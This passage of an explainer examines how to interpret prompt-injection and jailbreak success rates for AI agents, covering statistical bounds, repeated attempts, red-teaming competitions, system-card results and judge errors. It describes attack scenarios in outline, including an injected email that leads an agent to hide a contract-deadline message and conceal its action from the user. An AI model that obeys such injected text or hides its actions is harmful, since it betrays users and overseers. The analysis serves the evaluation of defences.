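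A single company would probably have no public reports of successful attacks in a given year, whichever agent it used. An absence of reports across a whole industry is stronger evidence. Among 1,000 such companies, we would expect about 18 public reports a year if they all used the resistant agent and about 310 if they all used the weak one. But nobody knows the real chance that a successful attack becomes public. If it were one in a million, even the weak agents would probably produce no reports.

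### When a success rate is a useful prediction

A high success rate is easier to interpret than a low one. If testers can hijack an agent with simple attacks, through a route open to outsiders, criminals probably can too.

A low attack success rate is evidence of safety only against attacks similar to those tested. If the testers used a fixed collection, the agent will probably resist people who copy those attacks, and such people may account for much of what it currently encounters on the web. To predict how it would fare against a capable attacker, the testers need to adapt to its defences and have at least as much information and as many attempts as that attacker. They also need to attack the version in use, with the same tools and safeguards, and pursue the goals and routes that matter to its owner. If strong testers still rarely succeed, weaker attackers will probably do no better, although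 someone may later discover a new method.

None of this establishes how closely a test rate of 1% or 10% matches the rate in everyday use. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing several agents' test rates with their later rates in use. A developer with many customers could do so by recording, with the customers' permission, what its agents read and did, and then checking how often the agents obeyed hostile instructions.

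Such a study would need a lot of data. If an agent meets hostile content in one task out of 100,000, as in the worked example, the developer would need 100 million tasks to observe about 1,000 attacks, which would take 100 days at a million tasks a day. About five of those attacks would succeed if the true success rate were 0.5%, and about 85 if it were 8.5%, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart.

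Nobody could read 100 million records by hand, so the developer would need a filter to find the attacks. The filter might miss the same well-disguised texts that fool the agent, which would make the measured success rate too low. The developer could check the filter by planting harmless imitation attacks in copies of the records.

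## What a finite number of tests can rule out

Even testers who choose realistic attacks can try only a small share of those a criminal might send. How much they can conclude depends on how many attacks they tried, which statistics handles well, and on how they chose them, which it handles much less well.

### When every attack fails

Suppose that a share $p$ of all attacks would succeed, and that testers pick $n$ attacks at random. Each attack fails with probability $1-p$, so all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of $p$ that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

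$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the upper bound is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 attacks without a success, the upper bound is 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million attacks without a success.

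Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the July test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic had switched on "auto mode", which checks what the agent reads for injected instructions and blocks actions that look dangerous. With $n = 129$, the upper bound, which is the highest success rate that the test leaves plausible, is about 2.3%. Laplace's rule, which Moulton and colleagues used, gives a best guess at the success rate of 1/131, or about 0.8%.

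An upper bound on the success rate can be enough to make a decision. In the earlier example with invented figures, a company faced 3,650 attacks a year, lost £1,000 on average from each success and could buy a filter for £200,000. The filter pays for itself only if more than about 5.5% of attacks succeed. If the company's agent had passed 129 random tests without a failure, or even 55, the company could decline the filter without knowing whether the true rate was 2% or zero.

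### Counting scenarios instead of attempts

Anthropic's attackers made ten attempts in each scenario, or 1,290 in total. Applying the rule of three to all 1,290 would lower the bound to 0.23%, but this would treat ten attempts in one scenario as attempts in ten different scenarios.

Anthropic's results without the extra safeguards show why that is a mistake. With extended reasoning switched on, 3.70% of the attempts against the unprotected model succeeded, or about 48. If every attempt had the same chance, those successes would have fallen in about 40 of the 129 scenarios. They actually fell in 11. The attackers succeeded repeatedly in a few scenarios and never in the others, so a tenth attempt in a scenario reveals much less than a first attempt in a new one. The cautious choice is to use 129 in the formula. (The 3.70% describes the model alone. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, the product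 it tested, always has at least some safeguards.)

The difference is larger in Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded without safeguards. All of those successes, about 15, were in the same scenario, so the rate is less precise than it would be if the 2,800 attempts were independent. If 14 randomly chosen scenarios include one that attackers can break, the same 95% standard leaves open the possibility that almost 30% of similar scenarios are breakable.

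### Why attackers are not a random sample

The rule of three assumes that testers draw attacks at random from those that matter. Anthropic selected its 129 scenarios by hand, and criminals select their attacks too. If there were 1,000 possible attacks on an agent and exactly one worked, a random sample of 129 would miss it 87% of the time. The testers would then correctly report an upper bound of 2.3%, since only 0.1% of the attacks work, but a criminal who found the working attack would succeed almost every time.

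The test may also have been harder than real life. Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers, who could practise on the test scenarios, and chose scenarios in which the agent was certain to see the hostile content.

The 2.3% figure means that if the same attackers had ten tries at each of many more scenarios of the same kind, they would probably break fewer than 2.3% of them. It is not a bound on how often criminals will succeed. Anthropic also got no successes in 129 scenarios with extended reasoning switched off, but the scenarios were the same, so this second result does not double the sample.

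### When the attacker can try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The success within $k$ attempts is then

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures that allow a check of this formula. They come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan:

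| Attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for 100. Differences in difficulty between scenarios can explain the gap. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of the scenarios and work 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, which almost exactly matches the reported rates. After 100 attempts, the attacker has broken nearly every scenario that can be broken, so further attempts achieve little.

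This mixture is only one possibility. A one-attempt rate of 4.7% is compatible with any 100-attempt rate between 4.7% and 99%. The rate would be lowest if attacks always succeeded in 4.7% of scenarios and never in the rest, and highest if all scenarios were equally hard to attack. Testers who want both rates have to measure both, because the reverse calculation is just as uncertain. A 100-attempt rate of 63% is compatible with any one-attempt rate between 1% and 63%.

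According to Anthropic, Gray Swan took the attacks from a public competition and kept those that had worked against several models, so the 4.7% is also not the success rate of a typical attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes that competition, reports that nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and that roughly 3.4% succeeded. Yet participants got every model to commit every type of violation they were aiming for, so the average reveals little about persistent attackers.

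An average success rate also depends on which targets people choose. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 hacking challenges involving language models. 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but participants eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took up. The success rate was 28.14% for the easiest challenge and 0.03% for the hardest, which attracted about a quarter of all attempts. Leaving out that challenge would raise the overall rate to about 2.6% with no change in the attackers' skill.

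### Predicting success after more attempts

Testers can often make only 100 attempts per request, while an attacker could make thousands. To predict what the attacker would achieve, testers need to know how difficulty varies across requests. For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the average of that chance across many requests can shrink much more slowly. As attempts increase, the hardest requests account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

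Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method of prediction for jailbreaks. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ describes how many requests are very hard. If $A_n$ is the share of requests that an attacker breaks within $n$ attempts, the prediction for a larger number $N$ is

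$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of requests that remain unbroken. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

They also found that one-attempt success rates can misrank attack methods. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a method that randomly changes the wording was less successful than a more sophisticated method on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer who compared the two only on single attempts would therefore prioritize defenses against the wrong method.

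The prediction for 1,000 attempts depends on the assumed curve. A Beta curve that passes through the Opus 4.5 results for 10 and 100 attempts gives about 81%, while the mixture of breakable and unbreakable scenarios stays at 63%. The Beta curve fits these data less well, since it gives 7.6% for a single attempt, well above the reported 4.7%. But three measurements are not enough to tell whether the remaining 37% of scenarios are unbreakable or just very hard to break. Feng and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, so their formula does not cover an attacker who learns from failures.

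### Estimating what nobody has found

All these calculations concern attacks that testers already know how to make. Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have yet to see. Suppose that a biologist has caught 100 butterflies, eight of which belong to species caught only once. At the moment of its capture, any of those eight would have been new if the biologist had caught it last. About 8% of catches therefore bring in something the others do not, and 8% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. In general, if $f_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once in $n$ catches,

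$$\text{chance that the next catch is new} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is the Good-Turing estimator. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

The Good-Turing estimator uses the number of events seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next event will be new. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, the automated testing of programs with large numbers of generated inputs. If a fuzzer has found no bugs, the number of bugs seen once is zero, so the estimate is also zero even though bugs may remain. *STADS* therefore counts the parts of the program that each input reaches. A new bug is one kind of new event, so the chance that the next input reveals a bug cannot be higher than the chance that it does something new. Testers can stop once the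 estimated chance of something new falls below a limit they have set.

Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example of how this can go wrong in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. After 99 runs of a program, four parts have been reached by only one run, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 4%. The hundredth run enters a long, rarely used branch and reaches about 1,000 new parts. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme therefore count the runs that reached at least one part no other run reached. There are three, which gives an estimate of 3%. As with counting scenarios instead of attempts, this works because events that occur together should count once. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the original estimator's.

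Estimates can also be too low when the tester adapts. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reached new parts of the program and alter them further, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the test. Estimators that assume a constant chance therefore substantially underestimate the remaining risk. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this "adaptive bias" and proposes new estimators to correct for it. An adaptive attacker targeting an AI agent creates the same problem. After 200 attempts, the attacker may be much better than their average success rate over those attempts suggests.

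Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 attempts on an agent and succeed with 12 distinct methods, five of which worked only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt reveals a new working method is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. At that rate, the team can expect to find about one new method per 200 further attempts, at least for a while, which helps it decide whether to keep testing. The overall success rate does not provide this information, because it is the same whether one method worked 50 times or 50 methods worked once each.

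The estimate depends on how the team sorts attacks into methods. If the team counts every change of wording as a new method, the estimate will be much higher. Testers who have found no successful attacks can't easily use Böhme's indirect method, because a language model performs much the same calculations whatever text it is given and so has no obvious equivalent of the parts of a program. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's.

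### Forecasting failures from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether an attempt succeeded. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, a test that sends the request once will usually record a refusal, but that failure rate matters when the model answers billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) got more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing.

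Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given request produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each request in a small test.
2. Convert it into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity.
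4. Extend the line to find the score of a request so extreme that only one in $n$ exceeds it.

The line has the equation

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

where the data determine $a$ and $b$. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It shows that the highest values of many different distributions follow a few common patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution.

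The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When it used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes tested for this task, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than only the highest.

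An error of a factor of ten matters a lot to a company calculating its losses, which might expect 18 successful attacks a year and get 180. It matters less to a developer who wants to know whether a failure that never appeared in testing is likely to appear after release. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the most effective request would work more than half the time.

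Many small risks can also add up. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one will do so about 63% of the time. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single request was likely to produce a harmful answer.

These forecasts assume that requests after release come from the same source as those in the test and that attackers do not adapt. For accidental failures, a developer can come close to meeting the first assumption by sampling real use. For prompt injection, an attacker's most effective text may be unlike anything in the sample, so extrapolating from the test results would give no information about it.

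Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare failures in stages. To estimate a chance of one in 10,000 directly, testers would need tens of thousands of prompts. Instead, they can find the worst tenth of a small sample, generate more prompts at least that bad, find the worst tenth of those, and continue. Four stages of 10% each give

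$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. Their method requires a measure of severity, so that testers can tell which harmless results are closest to failure. Length is easy to measure, but with an injection the agent often either sends the file or does not, so testers would need some way to score a near miss.

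The estimates also varied substantially with the program that generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues advise using the estimates to compare models under the same conditions, not to measure how often failures occur in real use.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Engineers faced the same limits when computers began to control aircraft. Regulators required some systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could know that a program met the requirement.

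Suppose that a program has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, that its failure rate is constant and that the observer knows nothing else about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculated the probability that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing as

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Setting $t$ equal to $t_0$ gives one half. A program that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of working for another 1,000. For a program to have an even chance of working for a billion hours without failure, the observer would first need to watch it work for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

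The same formula works with attacks in place of hours. If an agent has withstood 129 randomly chosen attacks, it has an even chance of withstanding the next 129. In the worked example, the company faced 3,650 attacks a year, and the chance that all of them would fail is 129/3,779, or about 3.4%. The true rate of successful attacks may well be low enough for many years to pass without one, but 129 tests are too few to show that. To have a 95% chance of a year without a successful attack, the agent would first have to withstand about 69,000 attacks in testing.

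Prior knowledge can strengthen the conclusion, but it needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. That observer must already have believed nearly as much before the test began. For prompt injection, a design that prevents certain actions can provide such knowledge about those actions. A developer's general record is weaker support, because each new model may differ from earlier ones in ways nobody has identified.

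Fixing the faults that testing finds does not remove the difficulty. In one set of data on a military control program, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults first, and the remaining ones are harder to find and less worthwhile to remove. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so high confidence in the changed program requires watching it run for a long time without failing. Retraining a model after a test creates the same doubt, because 10,000 failed attacks on the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

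A second layer of protection does not resolve the uncertainty either, because the layers may share weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini explained that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Anthropic designed the two layers of auto mode to fail independently, with one checking what the agent reads and the other what it does. It tested them together, so the result of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios does not depend on whether the layers fail independently.

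Computing has since become much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini's review of their argument, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noted that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible, but that this moved the doubt to whether the testing equipment and the program that judged the results were trustworthy. A developer can now run a million automated attacks on an agent, but if the judge misses half of the successful attacks, the true upper bound is twice what the rule of three gives. If the judge always misses one kind of successful attack, running more tests will not reveal the error.

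Littlewood and Strigini later clarified that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the money available, because some readers had taken it to be fixed. Their 1993 paper recommended designing the wider system around a computer so that nobody has to rely on the computer having an extremely low failure rate. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, engineers were to assume that critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 times it was needed, and to provide separate safety mechanisms. Requiring approval for an agent's riskiest actions follows the same principle.

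### What testers need to publish with a success rate

Readers can interpret an attack success rate only if the testers also state:

- how many scenarios they used, how many attempts they made in each, and how many scenarios had at least one success;
- how they chose the scenarios and attacks, and which real attacks these are supposed to represent;
- what the attacker knew, could learn from failed attempts and could spend;
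- which version of the system they attacked, with which tools and safeguards, and what has changed since;
- what counted as a success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong;
- the range of rates compatible with the result, including when no attack succeeded.

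## Can repeated tests compare systems and show progress?

Companies choosing an agent want to know which one attackers hijack least often, and developers want to know whether a new model resists attacks better than the last. Testers can answer both questions without knowing the exact rate at which criminals succeed, because a test that doubles every agent's apparent hijacking rate still ranks the agents correctly. The comparison becomes unreliable when testers treat some agents differently from others or change the test between models.

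### Thirteen models in one competition

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The organisers counted about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes, as they report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

The study used 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each, a participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a code file, and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant tries to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the participant also had to get the agent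 to hide the harmful action from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply concealed it.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four trial scenarios, participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13.

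The concealment rule affects the size of this gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the rule in only about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 met it in about a quarter of its harmful actions, which implies a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. If every harmful action counts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate is about eight times that of Opus 4.5, rather than 17 times. The larger ratio suits a company whose staff would notice and undo an unconcealed mistake, while the smaller one suits a company worried about irreversible payments.

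General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about equally well on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success rates was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Success rates also varied with the type of work. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it called tools.

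### How the participants affect the rate

A competition's success rate depends on what the participants do as well as on the models. The organisers divided successes by all attempts, including those in which people were only trying out ideas, which gave a rate of 3.2%. The rate was 12.8% for the 67,634 attacks that participants formally submitted for judging.

A few skilled people also had a large influence on the results. The organisers grouped successful attacks that were nearly identical and found that one participant had written all 63 in the largest group. With small changes, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Several models might have looked safer if that person had not taken part.

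To limit uneven effort across models, the organisers hid the models' names and randomly chose which model each participant saw first. Most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so a model did not get a much higher rate just because people attacked it more. The models' ranking also stayed much the same throughout, which makes it more trustworthy than the rates.

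The steady growth in successes also means that participants who kept attacking even the most resistant models kept succeeding. More attempts would not necessarily have broken every scenario, though. After about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, participants had not broken 24 of the 37 scenarios, and repeat successes in the other 13 counted toward the total.

The organisers call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, in which the attacker plants one text and the agent responds once. Participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a criminal would usually have to guess. Rates in everyday use are therefore probably lower, but the figures are not a strict maximum. The participants ranged from beginners to experts, so a skilled criminal might do better than their average, as might an attacker who can respond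 to the agent over several turns.

The organisers warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, because participants spread their effort unevenly across models and methods. They had also asked developers to switch off external safeguards, such as filters, that a commercial product might include.

Giving every model the same attacks removes the differences in effort. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten other models rarely worked against Opus 4.5, and none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B did. Attacks that get past a resistant model seem to exploit weaknesses that most models share, while simpler attacks work only on weaker models.

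Opus 4.5 also came first in this test, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. But the change of method moved Gemini 2.5 Pro out of last place. Its rate was 45%, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

### An earlier competition

In Gray Swan's previous competition, held in March and April 2025, 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, compared with 3.2% in the later one. These two rates do not show how much agents improved, because participants in the earlier competition attacked other models in other scenarios, did not have to conceal the result, and could also attack by chatting with the agent directly. The attack route made a large difference. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives average success rates, counted per user session, of 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct attacks. A change in the mix of the two would change the overall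 rate even if no model improved.

Gray Swan turned 4,700 of the successful attacks from that competition into a fixed test called Agent Red Teaming (ART) and ran it on 19 models. With one attempt per task, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the tasks. After ten attempts, most models had broken their rules on nearly every task.

By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART because its models had achieved perfect or nearly perfect results for several releases. Those results show progress against those 4,700 attacks, but they are much weaker evidence of how the newer models would fare against people who could adapt to them. Once models stop failing, the test also can no longer distinguish between them.

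### A series with a changing test

Anthropic replaced ART with a test that Gray Swan built from its newer competitions. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports that AI developers issue with new models. The test grew between July and September 2026. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | July test | September test |
|---|---|---|
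| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 1.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | Not given |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Not given |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | Not given |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | 9.2% |

The July test used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5. A new generation therefore does not always bring progress. The two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

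Comparisons between companies are less certain. In July, the Claude models had no extra safeguards, while the testers reached other companies' models through public services that may have had some. Any such safeguards would have helped Anthropic's competitors, so they cannot explain its lead. Anthropic cautioned that the results for one model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, were not directly comparable, because the attacks came from a competition in which participants had targeted that model. People adjust their attacks to the model they are attacking, which puts that model at a disadvantage when testers reuse the attacks.

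For September, Anthropic removed all such models from the results. The test now had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic also left on its standard classifiers, filters that block certain requests and can pass them to an older model. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Someone who compared Opus 4.8's July rate of 5.5% with Opus 5's September rate of 4.8% would conclude that little had changed.

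The new scenarios may have been harder. If the rate for Opus 5 had stayed at 2.0% in the 28 old scenarios, it would have had to average about 13.5% in the nine new ones to bring the overall rate to 4.8%. Anthropic did not publish separate results for the old and new scenarios, so outsiders cannot check whether the new ones were harder or separate that effect from the effect of the classifiers.

Two models were given both tests, and their results provide a rough link between the tests. The rate for one, released as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with different safeguards, rose by a factor of 2.5. The rate for the other, Opus 5, rose by a factor of 2.4. If the rate for Opus 4.8 had risen as much, it would have been about 13% in September, or 13 times the rate for Fable 5.1. Statisticians use a similar method to continue a price index when the basket of goods changes. This estimate relies on only two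 models, both from Anthropic, and assumes that the increase in difficulty would have been the same for Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1's low rate is also uncertain because only five of 7,124 runs ended in a successful attack. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the measured rate to more than twice as high. Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 is too large to be explained by that uncertainty, but another improvement of the same size would be hard to detect with this test.

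### A test of the wrong model

Anthropic's September results for coding agents appear to contradict this progress. Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write injections, was allowed 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning on, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, although Fable 5.1 had done better in the larger test.

The 9.26% is almost entirely a result for Opus 4.8, because it answered 95% of the coding requests. The classifiers treated most of them as possible cyberattacks and passed them to Opus 4.8. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

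The same change affected Opus 5. In July, 0.56% of Shade's attempts against it succeeded. In September, when Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, the success rate was nearly five times as high. Sonnet 5 serves as a control because none of its requests went to another model. Its success rate was 0.31% in July and 0.3% in September.

The 9.26% rate matters to a programmer who uses Fable 5.1 for work that often triggers the classifiers, because the older model will answer many of the requests. It is not useful for judging whether Anthropic's training has made its models more resistant. Additional filters that look for injected instructions reduced the rate for the whole system to 2.05%.

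Anthropic concluded that passing requests to Opus 4.8 had not made Fable 5.1 less resistant to attacks in the larger Gray Swan test. Attacks succeeded in 0.06% of runs that went to Opus 4.8 and in 0.07% of the others. This comparison is weak because the 0.06% is a single success in 1,653 runs, and because the classifiers mostly sent coding tasks to Opus 4.8. Attacks rarely succeeded in coding tasks, and most successes came in tasks that involved operating a computer.

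Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs it had described as "without thinking" had used extended reasoning, because a default setting had changed. Readers who compared the two sets of results in the July card to see whether reasoning helps were therefore partly comparing runs with reasoning to other runs with reasoning.

The coding series will soon have another break. Gray Swan has made a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic plans to use it as its main coding test. Success rates will probably jump, even for models that have not changed.

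### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, proposed two conditions for a sound comparison of success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each estimate must be accurate. Medical researchers would not compare two-year survival with one drug to three-year survival with another, however many patients they had. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak researchers sometimes make this kind of mistake.

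One group of researchers reported that their jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an established one. But they generated 392 replies to each request with their own method and picked the one most likely to count as harmful, while generating only one reply with the established method. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies, so repetition alone could explain the new method's higher success rate.

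Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition. They took 160 requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them undisguised to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. They collected 50 replies to each request, using a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. The earlier study had reported 31% for a single plain request and 88% for the best jailbreak method, which also had about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreak methods' apparent success may have come from trying many times. Gray Swan's test avoids this problem by giving attackers the same number of attempts against every model.

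Some of the 160 requests were also harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did. A model that answers such harmless requests will have a high "success rate" without producing anything harmful.

### Errors by the judge

An inaccurate judge can create a difference between two equally safe models. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

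$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose that half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and that the judge classifies 80% of attacks correctly for each model. For the first model, it recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. For the second, it recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30%. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, so the second model looks considerably less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately for each model and each attack method, which researchers rarely do.

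Another team found this problem in its own tests, where judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer but seldom made that mistake with other models. Prompt injection tests are less prone to such errors when a program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action. But the Arena relied on a language model to judge concealment in most scenarios, so differences in how models phrase their replies could have affected its rates.

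### Old attacks and new models

Even with a perfect judge and unchanged rules, a fixed set of attacks becomes an easier test over time. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then used it unchanged on the newer ones. Anthropic's browser test in September reused attacks that testers had developed against Opus 4.7. The Arena's transfer results suggest that such tests overstate how robust newer models are, since attacks that beat a weak model often fail against a stronger one. An attacker who practised on the new model might find attacks that weren't needed to beat the old ones.

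After the Arena competition, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. One purpose of the competition is to let developers use these attacks in training. The published results contain no evidence that any developer trained on the test itself. But when a model resists attacks from a competition whose data its developer has seen, it is unclear from the result whether the model has learned to resist injections in general or only attacks like those.

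New attacks help to answer that question, and the organisers plan to hold a competition every quarter. But each competition will have different scenarios and participants, so attack success rates will not be directly comparable from one to the next. The organisers could address this by including some older models each time. If attacks succeeded more often against an unchanged model than in the previous competition, the attacks would have become stronger or the scenarios harder to defend against.

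Repeated tests were easier to compare in research on image classifiers, because the limit on how far an attacker could change each pixel stayed the same. Researchers who invented a stronger attack years later could apply it to an old classifier within that limit and correct the old score. Nobody has found a comparable limit for text, and an old commercial model may no longer be available for a new test.

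### An attempt at a common standard

MLCommons, an industry group that publishes standard tests for AI systems, has tried to make jailbreak results comparable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes its first complete jailbreak test. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests to eight models, first in plain form and then disguised by known jailbreak methods, and judged all the replies by the same safety standard. MLCommons uses the term "resilience gap" for how much the jailbreaks added to the rate of unsafe replies, which is the rate for disguised requests minus the rate for plain ones.

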